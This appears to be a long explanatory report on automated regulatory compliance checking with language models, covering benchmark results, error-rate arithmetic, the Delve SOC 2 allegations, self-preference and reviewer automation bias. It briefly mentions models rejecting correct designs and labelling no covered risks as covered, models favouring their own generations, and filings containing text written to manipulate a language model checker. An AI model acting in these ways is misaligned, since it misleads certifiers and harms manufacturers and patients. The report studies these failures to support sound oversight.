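Gap analysis compares an organisation's existing measures with the ones that a rule requires. Mariyanayagam (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis*, tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 93 information security risks. An expert had identified the clauses that applied to each risk in ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, and in guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The organisation had taken no measures for a third of the risks, some measures for another third, and sufficient measures for the rest. Each model worked both from memory and with retrieval-augmented generation ("retrieval" in the table).

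| | GPT-5.1, memory | GPT-5.1, retrieval | Claude, memory | Claude, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ISO clause | 43.0% | 79.6% | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| Correct ENISA clause | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 35.5% |
| Exact level of coverage | 59.1% | 65.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Coverage within one level | 78.5% | 98.9% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| Risks called "covered" (31 were) | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Retrieval nearly doubled GPT-5.1's accuracy on ISO clauses but did not improve Claude's, apparently because Claude had already learned the catalogue in training. Without retrieval, neither model named a correct ENISA clause, probably because ENISA published the guidance only in June 2025. With retrieval, each model chose the correct clause only about a third of the time, although the search had included it among the five candidates in 63% of cases.

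The 98.9% in the table is less impressive than it looks because it counts an answer as correct even if it is one level off, so "partially covered" is accepted for a risk that the organisation had fully covered. GPT-5.1 with retrieval never used the label "covered". As a pass-or-fail checker, it would have produced no false passes but wrongly failed all 31 risks that were fully covered, the same result as a checker that always answers "fail".

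The models' confidence ratings were little help in spotting wrong answers. The models rated their own choice of clause from 1 to 10, and the median was 9 in all four set-ups. GPT-5.1 gave a rating of 7 or more to 49 wrong answers without retrieval and to 18 with it. A certifier that sent only low-confidence answers to a person would have let nearly all of these through.

### Fifteen out of fifteen

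A perfect score can also be weak evidence of a checker's accuracy. In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) tested a checker they had built for Canadian and Quebec law on fifteen short statements by invented governments. Ten broke the law and five did not, and the checker classified all fifteen correctly. One of the violations was a ban on all medicine exports to another country, including essential medicines for civilians. They note that a model may recognise such violations without consulting any law. They labelled the statements themselves and included no borderline cases.

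The small number of statements is a separate problem. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracy rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For fifteen correct answers out of fifteen, that range is 80% to 100%. For the ten violations alone, it is 72% to 100%, so the checker might miss more than a quarter of similar violations in the long run.

Establishing low error rates requires much larger tests. To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than 1% of violations, a certifier would need to test it on about 300 known violations with no misses. If 5% of products violate a rule, the certifier would have to examine about 6,000 products to find that many. Planting known faults in real files takes less work and avoids disagreement among experts about the right answer, but the faults have to resemble the ones manufacturers actually make.

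### Newer models

All ten models in AIReg-Bench now have stronger successors, some of which have been tested on related tasks. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked 110 questions about the AI Act and counted an answer as fully correct only if it met every point on an expert's checklist. GPT-5.5 with a simple document search got 89.4% of the answers fully correct. The best of five assistants built for such work by companies and a university got 90.3%, and three of the five scored well below GPT-5.5. These figures measure knowledge of the law, since the systems did not have to find anything in a manufacturer's file.

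The systems often failed on the same questions. One was about a private contractor that runs a region's gas supply and puts its own brand on an AI system it has adapted. Each of the eight systems' answers was graded several times, and a required point was missing in 39 of the 48 gradings. Some other shared failures are partly due to the answer key, which required a clear "no" where the systems wrote "not necessarily".

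Models err in different directions on different tasks. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test in which models review computer chip designs, they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. *RTLReviewBench* therefore advises teams to measure false rejections explicitly. GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction on the AI Act excerpts. A certifier can't assume that a model that is cautious with one type of document will be cautious with another.

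### Agreement is not an error rate

Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of a checker when most products comply. If 5% of products break a rule, a checker that passes everything agrees with a perfect expert 95% of the time but misses every violation.

In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026), GPT-5 checked short texts about healthcare companies against a rule that they must not draw on outside knowledge. A simple program had already identified the violations, nearly all of which involved the same word. GPT-5 agreed with the program on 78% of 299 texts, but it missed 65 of the 79 violations (82%). All 14 texts it flagged broke the rule, but so did 23% of the texts it passed.

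Kappa is a better warning here because it corrects for chance, and it was only 0.24. But neither kappa nor F1 separates false passes from false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 0.911 on the AI Act excerpts when Marino and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as compliant. If, for example, 50 of the 120 excerpts were compliant by this measure, the model could have failed 8 of them and given no false passes, or it could have passed all 50 along with 10 of the 70 non-compliant ones. Patients would prefer the first result and manufacturers the second, but both give an F1 of about 0.91.

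A model can also be right to fail a product but give the wrong reason. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) uses three increasingly strict criteria, which require the model to find the right place in the document, the right kind of problem, and the exact error. If a model fails an insulin pump because of its label when the real fault is in the alarm, the manufacturer may correct the label and resubmit the pump with the alarm still faulty.

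### What one pass is worth

A certifier needs to know the checker's miss rate, which is the share of violating products it passes, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of compliant products it fails. To work out how likely a product that passes is to comply, the certifier also needs the prevalence, which is the share of submitted products that violate the rule.

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 products, 5% violate a rule. The checker misses 10% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant products. This miss rate is lower than in several of the tests. GPT-4 missed about 15% of failures in the company's documents, and the system built by Kim and colleagues missed a fifth of violations in the Korean privacy cases.

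| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the rule | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Complies | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Total | 9,075 | 925 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,075 products that passed, 50 violate the rule, or 0.55%. Before the check, a buyer who picked a product at random had a 5% chance of getting a violator, so a pass cuts the risk to about a ninth of that. Flags are much less reliable. Only 450 of the 925 are correct, slightly under half, because most products are compliant and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

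Now suppose that 20% of the products violate the rule and the checker stays the same. It passes 200 of the 2,000 violators and 7,600 of the 8,000 compliant products, so 2.6% of passes are false. Flags become more reliable, with 1,800 of 2,200 correct. In general, if p is the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

```
false share of passes  = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

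correct share of flags = p × (1 − m) / (p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f)
```

A certifier can't simply copy a percentage from a published test, because the share of passes and flags that are correct depends on how many products violate the rule. In Roman and colleagues' data, the correct answer was "fail" for 41% of the questions. Suppose their checker kept the same error rates on a set of products where only 5% violated a rule. About 1% of its passes would then be false, instead of 12%, but only about one in six of its flags would be correct, instead of nearly three in four.

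A certifier that knows its checker's error rates can estimate the prevalence of violations from the share of products flagged. In the 5% example, the checker flagged 9.25% of all products. It would flag 5% if every product complied and 90% if every product violated the rule. The observed 9.25% is 4.25 points above the bottom of that 85-point range, and dividing 4.25 by 85 gives a prevalence of 5%.

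A checker that meets a 1% limit on each kind of error, as set in one draft clause on automated compliance, can still be wrong in half its findings of non-compliance. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 products violate a rule and the checker errs at exactly the limit. It catches 99 of the 100 violators but also flags 99 of the 9,900 compliant products. Its passes are much more reliable, with only one violator among 9,802. Such a tool would be suitable for choosing which products to inspect, but it would be unfair to withdraw a product from the market just because the tool had flagged it.

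### Where the simple calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes constant error rates, but in practice they may change with the products. If manufacturers use a similar tool to correct their files before they apply, violations become less prevalent, but those that remain are the ones such tools have difficulty detecting. The certifier's miss rate would then be higher than in its tests.

It also treats a product as a single question, but a real product must meet many requirements. Suppose a compliant insulin pump faces 50 requirements and the checker has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%. To keep false alarms to 5% of compliant pumps, the checker could wrongly fail only about one requirement in a thousand.

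A checker will also miss every violation of the rules it doesn't examine, however accurate it is on the rest. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twelve public tools, only two of which use AI. The tools covered the Act's risk classification more consistently than its rules on data governance and cybersecurity.

The operator of a checker can often reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. *ComplianceNLP* (2026), which looks for gaps in compliance with financial regulation, raises an alert when a score crosses a threshold. Its standard setting missed about 2.1 obligations per 100-page document and produced 1.3 false alerts a day. A more sensitive setting reduced the misses to 0.7 but raised the false alerts to 3.7 a day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error causes, which the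 counts do not measure. For example, one false pass on insulin dosing is much more serious than fifty on the wording of a label.

### Trying again

A manufacturer whose product fails can submit it again. If the checker misses 10% of violations and its errors are independent across attempts, the chance that a violating product fails five times in a row is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so it has a 41% chance of passing at least once. If the checker gives the same file the same result every time, the chance stays at 10%.

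Of the 500 violators in the first example, about 205 would pass within five attempts if the checker's errors were independent across attempts, and 50 would pass if the errors were identical each time. If compliant manufacturers also try up to five times, nearly all of them pass. With independent errors, about 2.1% of the products that pass would then violate the rule, almost four times the original share, even though the checker and the products are unchanged.

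One can measure how independent the errors are. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent the same 70 requests to current models through 14 commercial services, repeating each request five times a day on two days. Each request asked whether public FDA documents on a blood glucose meter met one requirement. In 12 of the 14 services, at least one request received different verdicts when repeated.

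One requirement was a study with at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times. The two runs with opposite verdicts cited different studies in the same document.

Most verdicts were stable, however. On the first day, through the companies' own services, the verdict changed for 11 of the 70 requests with Claude Opus 5.5 and for 6 with GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs of a day, but one or two of its verdicts changed overnight. Suzuki measured repeatability, not accuracy, so these figures do not show how many verdicts were wrong.

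Real errors therefore probably lie between the two extremes. Suppose a checker always passes 5% of violators, passes another 10% of them half the time, and never passes the rest. Its miss rate on a single attempt is again 10%. After five attempts, about 15% of violators have passed at least once, because nearly all of the 10% who pass half the time have got through.

Suzuki also built a system that returned identical output every time, using an open model on fixed hardware and software settings. With such a system, the same file can't fail on one run and pass on the next, and a certifier can show exactly how it reached an old result. But the system also repeats any mistake every time it checks the same file. A manufacturer that can run the same system privately can find out in advance whether its product will receive a false pass, and can rewrite the file until it does.

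A certifier can limit the damage by recording every attempt and not accepting a pass after a failure until the manufacturer has explained what it changed. It can also require products to pass two different checkers. If the checkers' errors were independent and both had the error rates in the first example, 1% of violating products would pass, or 5 instead of 50, but false alarms would rise from 475 to 926.

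That gain disappears if both checkers make the same mistakes. In AIReg-Bench, GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed more with each other (weighted kappa 0.92) than with the experts (0.775 and 0.730). Both were too lenient on 42.5% of the excerpts, so a pass from one added little to a pass from the other. *RTLReviewBench* recommends combining different models or settling their disagreements by simulating the chip, rather than asking one model repeatedly. For an insulin pump, the equivalent of simulation would be another laboratory test.

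## How a passed check can give false assurance

A laboratory test can reveal problems that rereading the file cannot. Suppose the file for an insulin pump contains a report that the alarm woke 96 of 100 sleepers, but the laboratory never ran the test. A model that marks the requirement as met has read the file correctly, and so has the assessor who confirms the result, but neither check shows whether the alarm wakes people.

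False assurance is confidence in a product's compliance that the check behind it does not justify. Unlike a false pass, it can occur even when the product follows every rule. If a pump passes without a test of its alarm, and the alarm happens to work well, the pass is correct, but it gives the hospital that buys the pump no good reason to rely on the alarm. False assurance also differs from a plain error, such as misreading a sales contract, because a model can read a product's file correctly and still be wrong about the product.

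False assurance can arise in at least eight ways:

| What goes wrong | Example with the insulin pump |
|---|---|
| The evidence does not match the product | The laboratory tested a pump with different tubing |
| Somebody invented or copied the evidence | The minutes describe a safety meeting that never took place |
| The checker applied the wrong rule or an old one | The tool compared the alarm with a withdrawn edition of the standard |
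| The checker reported an untested requirement as met | Nobody tried the low-battery warning, but the report lists it under "no faults found" |
| The manufacturer wrote the file to please the checker | The risk analysis contains all the expected phrases and little analysis |
| The same model wrote and judged the file | The model left out a hazard when writing and again when checking |
| The reviewer deferred to the tool | The assessor had the failed test in front of him and accepted the tool's pass |
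| One flaw affected many certificates | The tool misread the same clause for every pump |

### Evidence about a different product

Technical documentation describes a product at one moment, and the product then changes. A supplier replaces a valve, a factory moves, or programmers release an update. The documentation can also be false from the start, as when the French company PIP filled breast implants with a cheaper silicone than the one it had declared.

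Software can catch a mismatch that appears in the documents, such as a test report whose model number differs from the one on the label, or a test done before the last design change. It cannot detect a substitution that the manufacturer has kept out of the file.

The remedy is to take a pump from the production line or a warehouse, open it, and compare it with the documentation. The Medical Devices Regulation already requires notified bodies to test samples in connection with their unannounced audits. Such tests are expensive. A manufacturer that expects them may also prepare good units for the inspector, so samples bought on the open market are better evidence. Sampling shows that the pump matches the approved design, but not that the design was safe.

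For AI systems, the equivalent is to run the system and examine its data. BSI (2026), a British standards and certification group whose Dutch company is a notified body, objected to part of the Commission's proposal to simplify the AI Act, which it read as stopping notified bodies from reviewing or testing the training, validation and testing datasets of AI systems in products such as medical devices. BSI warned that bias and gaps in the data could then go undetected. BSI earns money from such assessments, and it was objecting to the proposal, not the text that legislators later adopted. But its technical point is sound, because a file can describe a dataset as representative of all patients when the dataset contains no children, and only someone who looks at the data can find that out.

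### Invented and boilerplate evidence

Many requirements concern events, such as a safety meeting, an emergency drill or a training course. The evidence is a record of the event, and it is much easier to produce a record than to hold the event. Instead of using a template with blank spaces for what happened, a dishonest company can use one that already contains an account and just add a date.

In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up founded in San Francisco in 2023, of selling this kind of evidence to hundreds of customers. Delve makes software that helps businesses obtain security certifications, and it promised to do this in days with AI agents. It had gone through the start-up programme Y Combinator, raised $32 million in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners, and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to the business magazine Inc.

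Most of the accusations concern SOC 2, an American report on how well a company protects data. It is voluntary, but large customers often demand it. The company describes its security measures, or controls, and an independent accounting firm tests them and writes the conclusions. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Accountants' professional rules forbid whoever sets up the controls from attesting that they work, much as a notified body may not design the pump it certifies.

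### What the investigation alleged

The affair began in late December 2025, when Delve's customers learned by email that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential draft reports had been open to the public. Delve's chief executive blamed human error and assured customers that their audit reports remained valid. DeepDelver (2026), who published the investigation *Delve*, worked for one of these customers and pooled information with people at others.

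Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked documents, 493 contained the same sentence about security software, and 492 contained the same ungrammatical sentence about security policies. According to DeepDelver, each customer supplied only a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and a chart of key staff. Some drafts lacked these items but already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion.

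The 259 Type II reports also had the same test conclusions. In every one, the auditor could not test the control for security incidents because none had occurred, and the sentence reporting this was missing the same word. Every report also stated that the company had made no significant staff changes and lost no customers during the period, which is very unlikely to be true of so many companies. If each had only a 2% chance of losing a customer in that time, the chance that none of the 259 did would be 0.98<sup>259</sup>, or about 0.5%.

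DeepDelver also wrote that the platform offered ready-made minutes of a board meeting, ten standard risks and three simulated security incidents for customers to accept. The author's company accepted minutes of a meeting it had never held. Delve allegedly marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for some employees who had done nothing.

The author's company has a motive to blame Delve, since it won business using policies it knew were inaccurate. But admitting this embarrasses the company, which makes that part of the account more believable.

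### Delve's reply and the missing evidence

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve rejected the accusations. The table lists the allegations, Delve's replies, and the evidence that could settle each dispute.

| Allegation | Delve's reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve writes the auditors' conclusions | It supplies drafts, and licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | The auditors' own records of their tests |
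| The reports are nearly identical | Companies adopt standard sets of controls, and the templates come from auditors | A comparison of the test results in final reports |
| Delve supplies fake evidence | It supplies templates, and customers must revise them | Proof that the meetings and drills took place |
| The auditors approve whatever they receive | They are accredited firms that other platforms also use | A count of the faults they found and the reports they refused |
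| Only 14 integrations collect data automatically | There are more than 120 automated integrations and subservices | A technical inspection of each connection |

Standardisation is a good explanation for identical lists of controls and even identical descriptions of tests, but it does not explain identical facts about different companies. Delve could still answer that the leaked documents were drafts and that auditors later corrected these statements. Some of the documents were certainly not finished reports, because their company names were random letters typed as a test.

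The dispute is therefore about what happened between the draft and the final report. DeepDelver compared drafts with customers' published reports and found that the only difference was the auditor's digital signature. The investigation gives two companies as examples and asserts that the same is true of the others. If that is right, the auditors either tested everything and agreed with every word of the draft, or did not do the tests. Their working records would show which, but Delve's reply does not include any.

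### Customers, investors and courts

Some customers decided to leave Delve without waiting for proof of the accusations against it. The software companies Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x said they were moving to rival platforms, Inc. reported. LiteLLM, which makes widely used software for connecting applications to language models, also left. It planned to obtain new certifications through a competitor, Vanta, and to hire an independent auditor, according to AllMind's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. Delve's founder denied the accusations and offered customers free new tests.

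TechCrunch's *Insight Partners scrubs investment post about Delve amid ‘fake compliance’ allegations* reports that Insight Partners took down an article explaining why it had invested in Delve. The trade publication Infinity Compliance reports that Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory and that a co-founder confirmed the two had parted ways. WeMoral, a company that sells whistleblowing software, describes the founders' response in *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. It says that in a video on 4 April they apologised for the inconvenience but said a "malicious actor" had bought Delve's product under false pretences and taken internal data. WeMoral also says that the American accountants' institute told its peer reviewers to look out for identical risk assessments and tests across different clients.

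In late March, attackers put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, and the recruiting company Mercor was among the victims. Mercor was not a Delve customer, but LiteLLM had displayed certifications obtained through Delve. An amended class action complaint filed in Texas on 5 April names Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a trade site, the complaint alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. That number matches the count of leaked SOC 2 documents, so it appears to include the unfinished drafts and test entries.

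WeMoral mentions another suit against Delve, filed in California on 21 April. Hausfeld, a law firm that sued Mercor there on the same day, does not mention Delve in its own summary, *Mercor Data Breach*. When ComplianceHub.Wiki described the first suits in April, the claims were unproven and no court had found any defendant liable.

The attack on LiteLLM does not prove that its certificates were worthless, since companies with carefully tested security also suffer attacks. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* identified Context AI as a second such customer, and the same reasoning applies there. To support the accusation, someone would have to show that a control listed as tested was missing and that it would have stopped the attack.

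### How much of this concerns AI

By DeepDelver's account, the platform used very little AI. The investigation describes pre-filled forms, uploaded screenshots and a script that copied company names into a master document. Office software could do all of this in the 1990s. The platform did include an AI assistant. If the account is accurate, the assistant was stricter than the auditors, because it flagged the author's evidence as insufficient more than half the time.

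The central allegation is that auditors signed conclusions they had not reached. That would be just as serious if people had typed every report by hand, and a more accurate model would not have prevented it. The affair is therefore poor evidence about how well language models judge compliance, but better evidence about incentives. The customer wanted a report quickly, Delve wanted to keep the customer, and the audit firms depended on Delve for business. The customer's own customers needed an accurate report but were not paying for the audit.

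Language models could make a scheme like this harder to expose. The investigators found the copied text with a simple search because the sentences were identical, including their mistakes. A model can describe the same imaginary board meeting in 500 different ways, with different names and plausible disagreements, so a search for repeated sentences would find nothing.

To guard against invented evidence, an auditor can check a company's evidence against sources the company does not control. The auditor can ask two directors separately about a meeting, get training records from the course provider, or read a system's settings instead of accepting a screenshot. These checks take time, and some events leave no outside trace. The checks also work only if somebody supervises the auditor, as accreditation bodies do for product certifiers.

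### The wrong rule, correctly applied

A checker can compare genuine evidence with the wrong requirement, for instance when the law or a standard has changed. A tool with an outdated list of standards would still accept the old excavator clause as sufficient.

Another cause is a wrong classification at the start. Suppose the manufacturer describes the insulin pump as a device that delivers a dose the patient has chosen, and does not mention that the pump adjusts the dose itself. The tool puts it in a lower risk class and selects a shorter list of requirements. Every answer after that may be correct, and the final report will show a complete set of passes.

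The tool should therefore record with each result the provision, its version, and the facts that led the tool to select it. Software has an advantage over human assessors here, because a certifier can rerun thousands of old files overnight when a rule changes and see which results differ. But a rerun detects only changes that have been encoded in the updated rules. If the encoder has missed a transitional provision, as in the Korean company data, the old and new results will agree and both will be wrong. Someone who has seen what the product does should check the classification separately.

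### Requirements that nobody tested

Reports often combine a statement that a test found no fault with a statement that no test took place. In the Delve documents, the entry on staff changes began with "No exceptions noted", followed by a note that the auditor could not test the control, so a reader who skims the results column would see a pass.

Another control required customers to have insurance against cyberattacks. The conclusion in all 259 Type II reports was that the auditor could not test it because no cyber incident had occurred. But an auditor can find out whether a company has insurance by asking for the policy. The conclusion seems to belong to a different control, and apparently nobody who signed any of the reports noticed.

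DeepDelver alleges the same pattern on a larger scale. One company's report purportedly covered five areas, including privacy and availability, but listed tests only for security. Delve also gave each customer a public "trust page" that listed security measures as complete before the customer had done any work.

A report should list untested requirements as "evidence missing", not among the passes, and state how many there are. It should also name the test behind each pass, so that a certifier can't record a pass without one. The pump's report might list 46 of 50 requirements as tested by the laboratory and the other four, including the low-battery warning, as "evidence missing". These counts can still mislead, because a certifier could test the 46 easy requirements and leave out dosing accuracy. Some controls, such as incident response, may also not be used during the audit. A company that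 has had no security incident can test its response with a realistic drill, though this takes more work than declaring the control untestable.

### Files written for the checker

Manufacturers learn what wording an automated checker accepts. If a tool accepts a risk analysis once it finds a statement that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks, manufacturers will include that statement, whether or not anyone has compared the two. The filing is then more likely to pass, but the product is no safer. This can happen without dishonesty, because consultants will recommend the wording that worked last time. A filing can also contain text written to manipulate a language model into a favourable verdict.

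Security questionnaires, which large companies send to their suppliers, provide a small example. In the Delve investigation, the platform's AI answered about 70% of the questions on them. It relied on the company's policies, which Delve had written and the company had adopted unchanged. The answers therefore stated that the company managed its laptops centrally, rehearsed restoring its backups, and had paid experts to spend 200 hours trying to break into its systems. None of this was true, even though the AI had apparently read the policies correctly.

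Some buyers accepted the answers. Others exposed the problem by asking to see the original report on the attempted break-in instead of a description of the report. The company had none to show and lost several deals as a result.

A certifier can request a few original records at random, such as the raw measurements from an alarm test. Manufacturers are entitled to know the requirements in advance, but they don't need to know which records the certifier will ask for. Random requests help less against a manufacturer willing to forge raw data, although forging consistent data takes more effort than writing a reassuring paragraph.

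### One model as author and judge

A manufacturer may use a language model to draft its technical documentation, and the notified body may use the same model to review it. Researchers have found that models tend to give higher ratings to text they generated, which is known as self-preference.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models comparing summaries of news articles preferred their own, even where human readers found the alternatives equally good. GPT-4 could pick out its own text with 73.5% accuracy. Training models to recognise their own text better made the preference stronger, which suggests that self-recognition and self-preference are linked.

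Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied a task closer to file review in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They had models choose between CVs with equivalent content. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their CVs with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. Technical files are longer than CVs, and style preferences have less room to affect a checker that compares files with specific requirements. But they could easily affect its answer to an open-ended question, such as whether a risk analysis is "thorough".

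Knowing which company made a model is not enough to predict whether it will be too lenient. An OpenAI model wrote the excerpts in AIReg-Bench, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged them too leniently, but OpenAI's GPT-5 did not.

Shared omissions may be a bigger problem than favouritism. Suppose a model drafts the pump's risk analysis and leaves out the danger that a child could press the dose button. When the same model reviews the analysis, it has to work out for itself what a complete analysis should contain, and it is likely to miss the same danger. It would then pass the analysis as complete.

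A certifier can require manufacturers to state which model drafted the file, then review it with a different one. It can also check the hazards in the file against another source, such as reports of accidents with similar pumps. But manufacturers may not know or admit which model their consultants used, and reviewing with a different model gives only partial protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

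### Reviewers who follow the tool

Human reviewers are supposed to catch the model's errors, and experiments in medicine have measured how often they fail to. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the ratings deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
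|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still misjudged more than half the scans.

Training in the use of AI does not remove the effect either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given correct advice.

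Neither experiment involved product assessors, who usually have days to review a file and can ask the manufacturer questions. But unlike an assessor working from a model's summary, the doctors had the scan or the patient's history in front of them, so they could have found every error by looking.

One remedy is for the assessor to record a judgement before seeing the tool's result, so that any disagreement is on record and somebody has to resolve it. This loses most of the time the tool would save, because the assessor has to read the evidence as if there were no tool. A certifier could reserve the procedure for requirements where a failure would be most dangerous, such as those on dosing, and for a random share of the rest, to cover requirements that nobody had thought dangerous.

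### One flaw, many certificates

Suppose a certifier issues 10,000 certificates. If its assessors work separately and make occasional mistakes, 100 certificates might be wrong, each for an unrelated reason. Now suppose one tool reviews all the files and makes no random mistakes, but misreads the rule on wireless alarms. If 8% of the products have such an alarm, 800 certificates are based on the same misreading. The tool would still have scored 100% on any test set without wireless alarms.

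A hospital may buy pumps from several manufacturers to avoid depending on one, then find that they all have the same fault because the same compliance tool missed it in each. The certifier may then have to suspend hundreds of certificates at once, which could leave patients without pumps.

The Delve documents show how a change in one master text spreads. According to DeepDelver, a sentence about organisation charts gained the word "The" in reports generated from early August 2025 onwards. A false test result added to the master text on the same day would have reached the same reports.

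A shared flaw is easy to trace once somebody has found the first case, though finding that case is difficult. The certifier can then search its records for every file with a wireless alarm and correct them together, which it couldn't do for a hundred unrelated human mistakes.

Random physical sampling is well suited to this. If a flaw affects a share s of the certified products, the chance that a random sample of n products contains at least one of them is:

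```
chance of including an affected product = 1 − (1 − s)^n
```

| Share of products affected | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 8% | 36 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | about 600 |

So a certifier could probably catch the wireless alarm problem by testing 36 products out of 10,000. Rare flaws need much larger samples, so it makes sense to take extra samples of new designs and of products that could kill someone. The certifier should still draw the main sample at random rather than let the tool choose it, because a tool that has misread the rule on wireless alarms will rate the affected products as safe and leave them out.

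Even if the sample includes an affected pump, the laboratory can still miss the fault. If it gets its list of tests from the tool that misread the rule, it will test the wireless alarm against that misreading and confirm the pass. An independent re-check has to be done by people who have not seen the first result, starting from the pump and the text of the law.

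## Evidence from tax software

People have used software to prepare tax returns for decades, and tax authorities independently check some returns each year in audits. Tax is an easier test of automated compliance than product law because most tax rules produce a number and there are a great many cases. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the United States, 90% of filers filed electronically in 2020 and more than 72 million people prepared their returns without a professional.

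Regulated products differ from tax returns in three relevant ways. Employers and banks send the tax authority their own figures, which it can compare with the return, but often only the manufacturer can say how an insulin pump's alarm performed in a test. A pump may also be faulty even if its documentation is perfect, whereas a return needs no further inspection if its facts and sums are correct. Finally, the authority can correct most tax errors later with a bill or a refund, but nobody can reverse the harm from an insulin overdose.

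### From interview to return

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) divides tax filing into three steps. The taxpayer collects documents such as wage statements and enters the information in the software, and a program called a tax engine then calculates the return. Most software collects the information through interview questions, such as whether the taxpayer has children in day care or uses a car for work, and puts the answers in the correct forms.

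The engine is conventional code. To fill in the wages line on the main form, it adds up the wages from all the wage statements and subtracts certain kinds of pay that belong elsewhere. Other lines use the result. The taxpayer's filing status, such as single or married filing jointly, affects thousands of later calculations, so one wrong answer can cause errors throughout the return.

Tax software can fail to ask users a relevant question. For the 2005 tax year, the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), tested several free tax programs on four invented taxpayers. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues recount that some programs never asked about the special relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina, so people entitled to it would not have received it. Users can also type a wrong figure, and programmers can misread a rule or forget to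 update it. Programmers' mistakes are hard to find because, as Bock and colleagues point out, the IRS provides no set of correct answers to check the software against.

### Testing without an answer key

Metamorphic testing needs no answer key because it compares two of the program's results. The tester prepares two returns that differ in one detail and checks that the tax changes as the law requires.

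The earned income tax credit reduces the tax of people on low and moderate wages. In 2020, a married couple filing jointly could not receive it if their income was above $56,844. In the first row of the table, an invented couple with an income of $60,000 claims the credit. In the second row, the tester changes a taxpayer's age from 64 to 65, which increases their deduction.

| Change | What the law requires | Refund before | Refund after | Result |
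|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple claims a $1,000 credit | Refund stays the same | $400 | $1,400 | Fail |
| Taxpayer is 65 instead of 64 | Refund does not fall | $700 | $900 | Pass |

The program must be wrong about the couple, because it raised their refund by a credit they cannot claim. The tester can tell this without knowing whether $400 was the right refund. The older taxpayer's $900 is plausible but may still be wrong. If the program used the wrong tax rate for everybody, both refunds in a pair would be wrong, and the pair could still pass the test.

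Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues worked with tax and legal experts to write 16 such relations, then tested four yearly versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. Their tool takes one return, varies it at random, and compares the results. The researchers count 90 passes in a row as very strong evidence that at least 95% of similar variations would pass.

In 15 minutes the tool generated more than 18,000 tests of the income limit, and the 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver failed all of them. It accepted the credit the user entered and did not check the couple's income. The 2018, 2019 and 2021 versions passed, but Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues attribute the 2021 result to a change in the law, not a repair. When a checker that failed a test later passes it, a certifier should find out why before trusting the checker.

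### SARA and the price of an error

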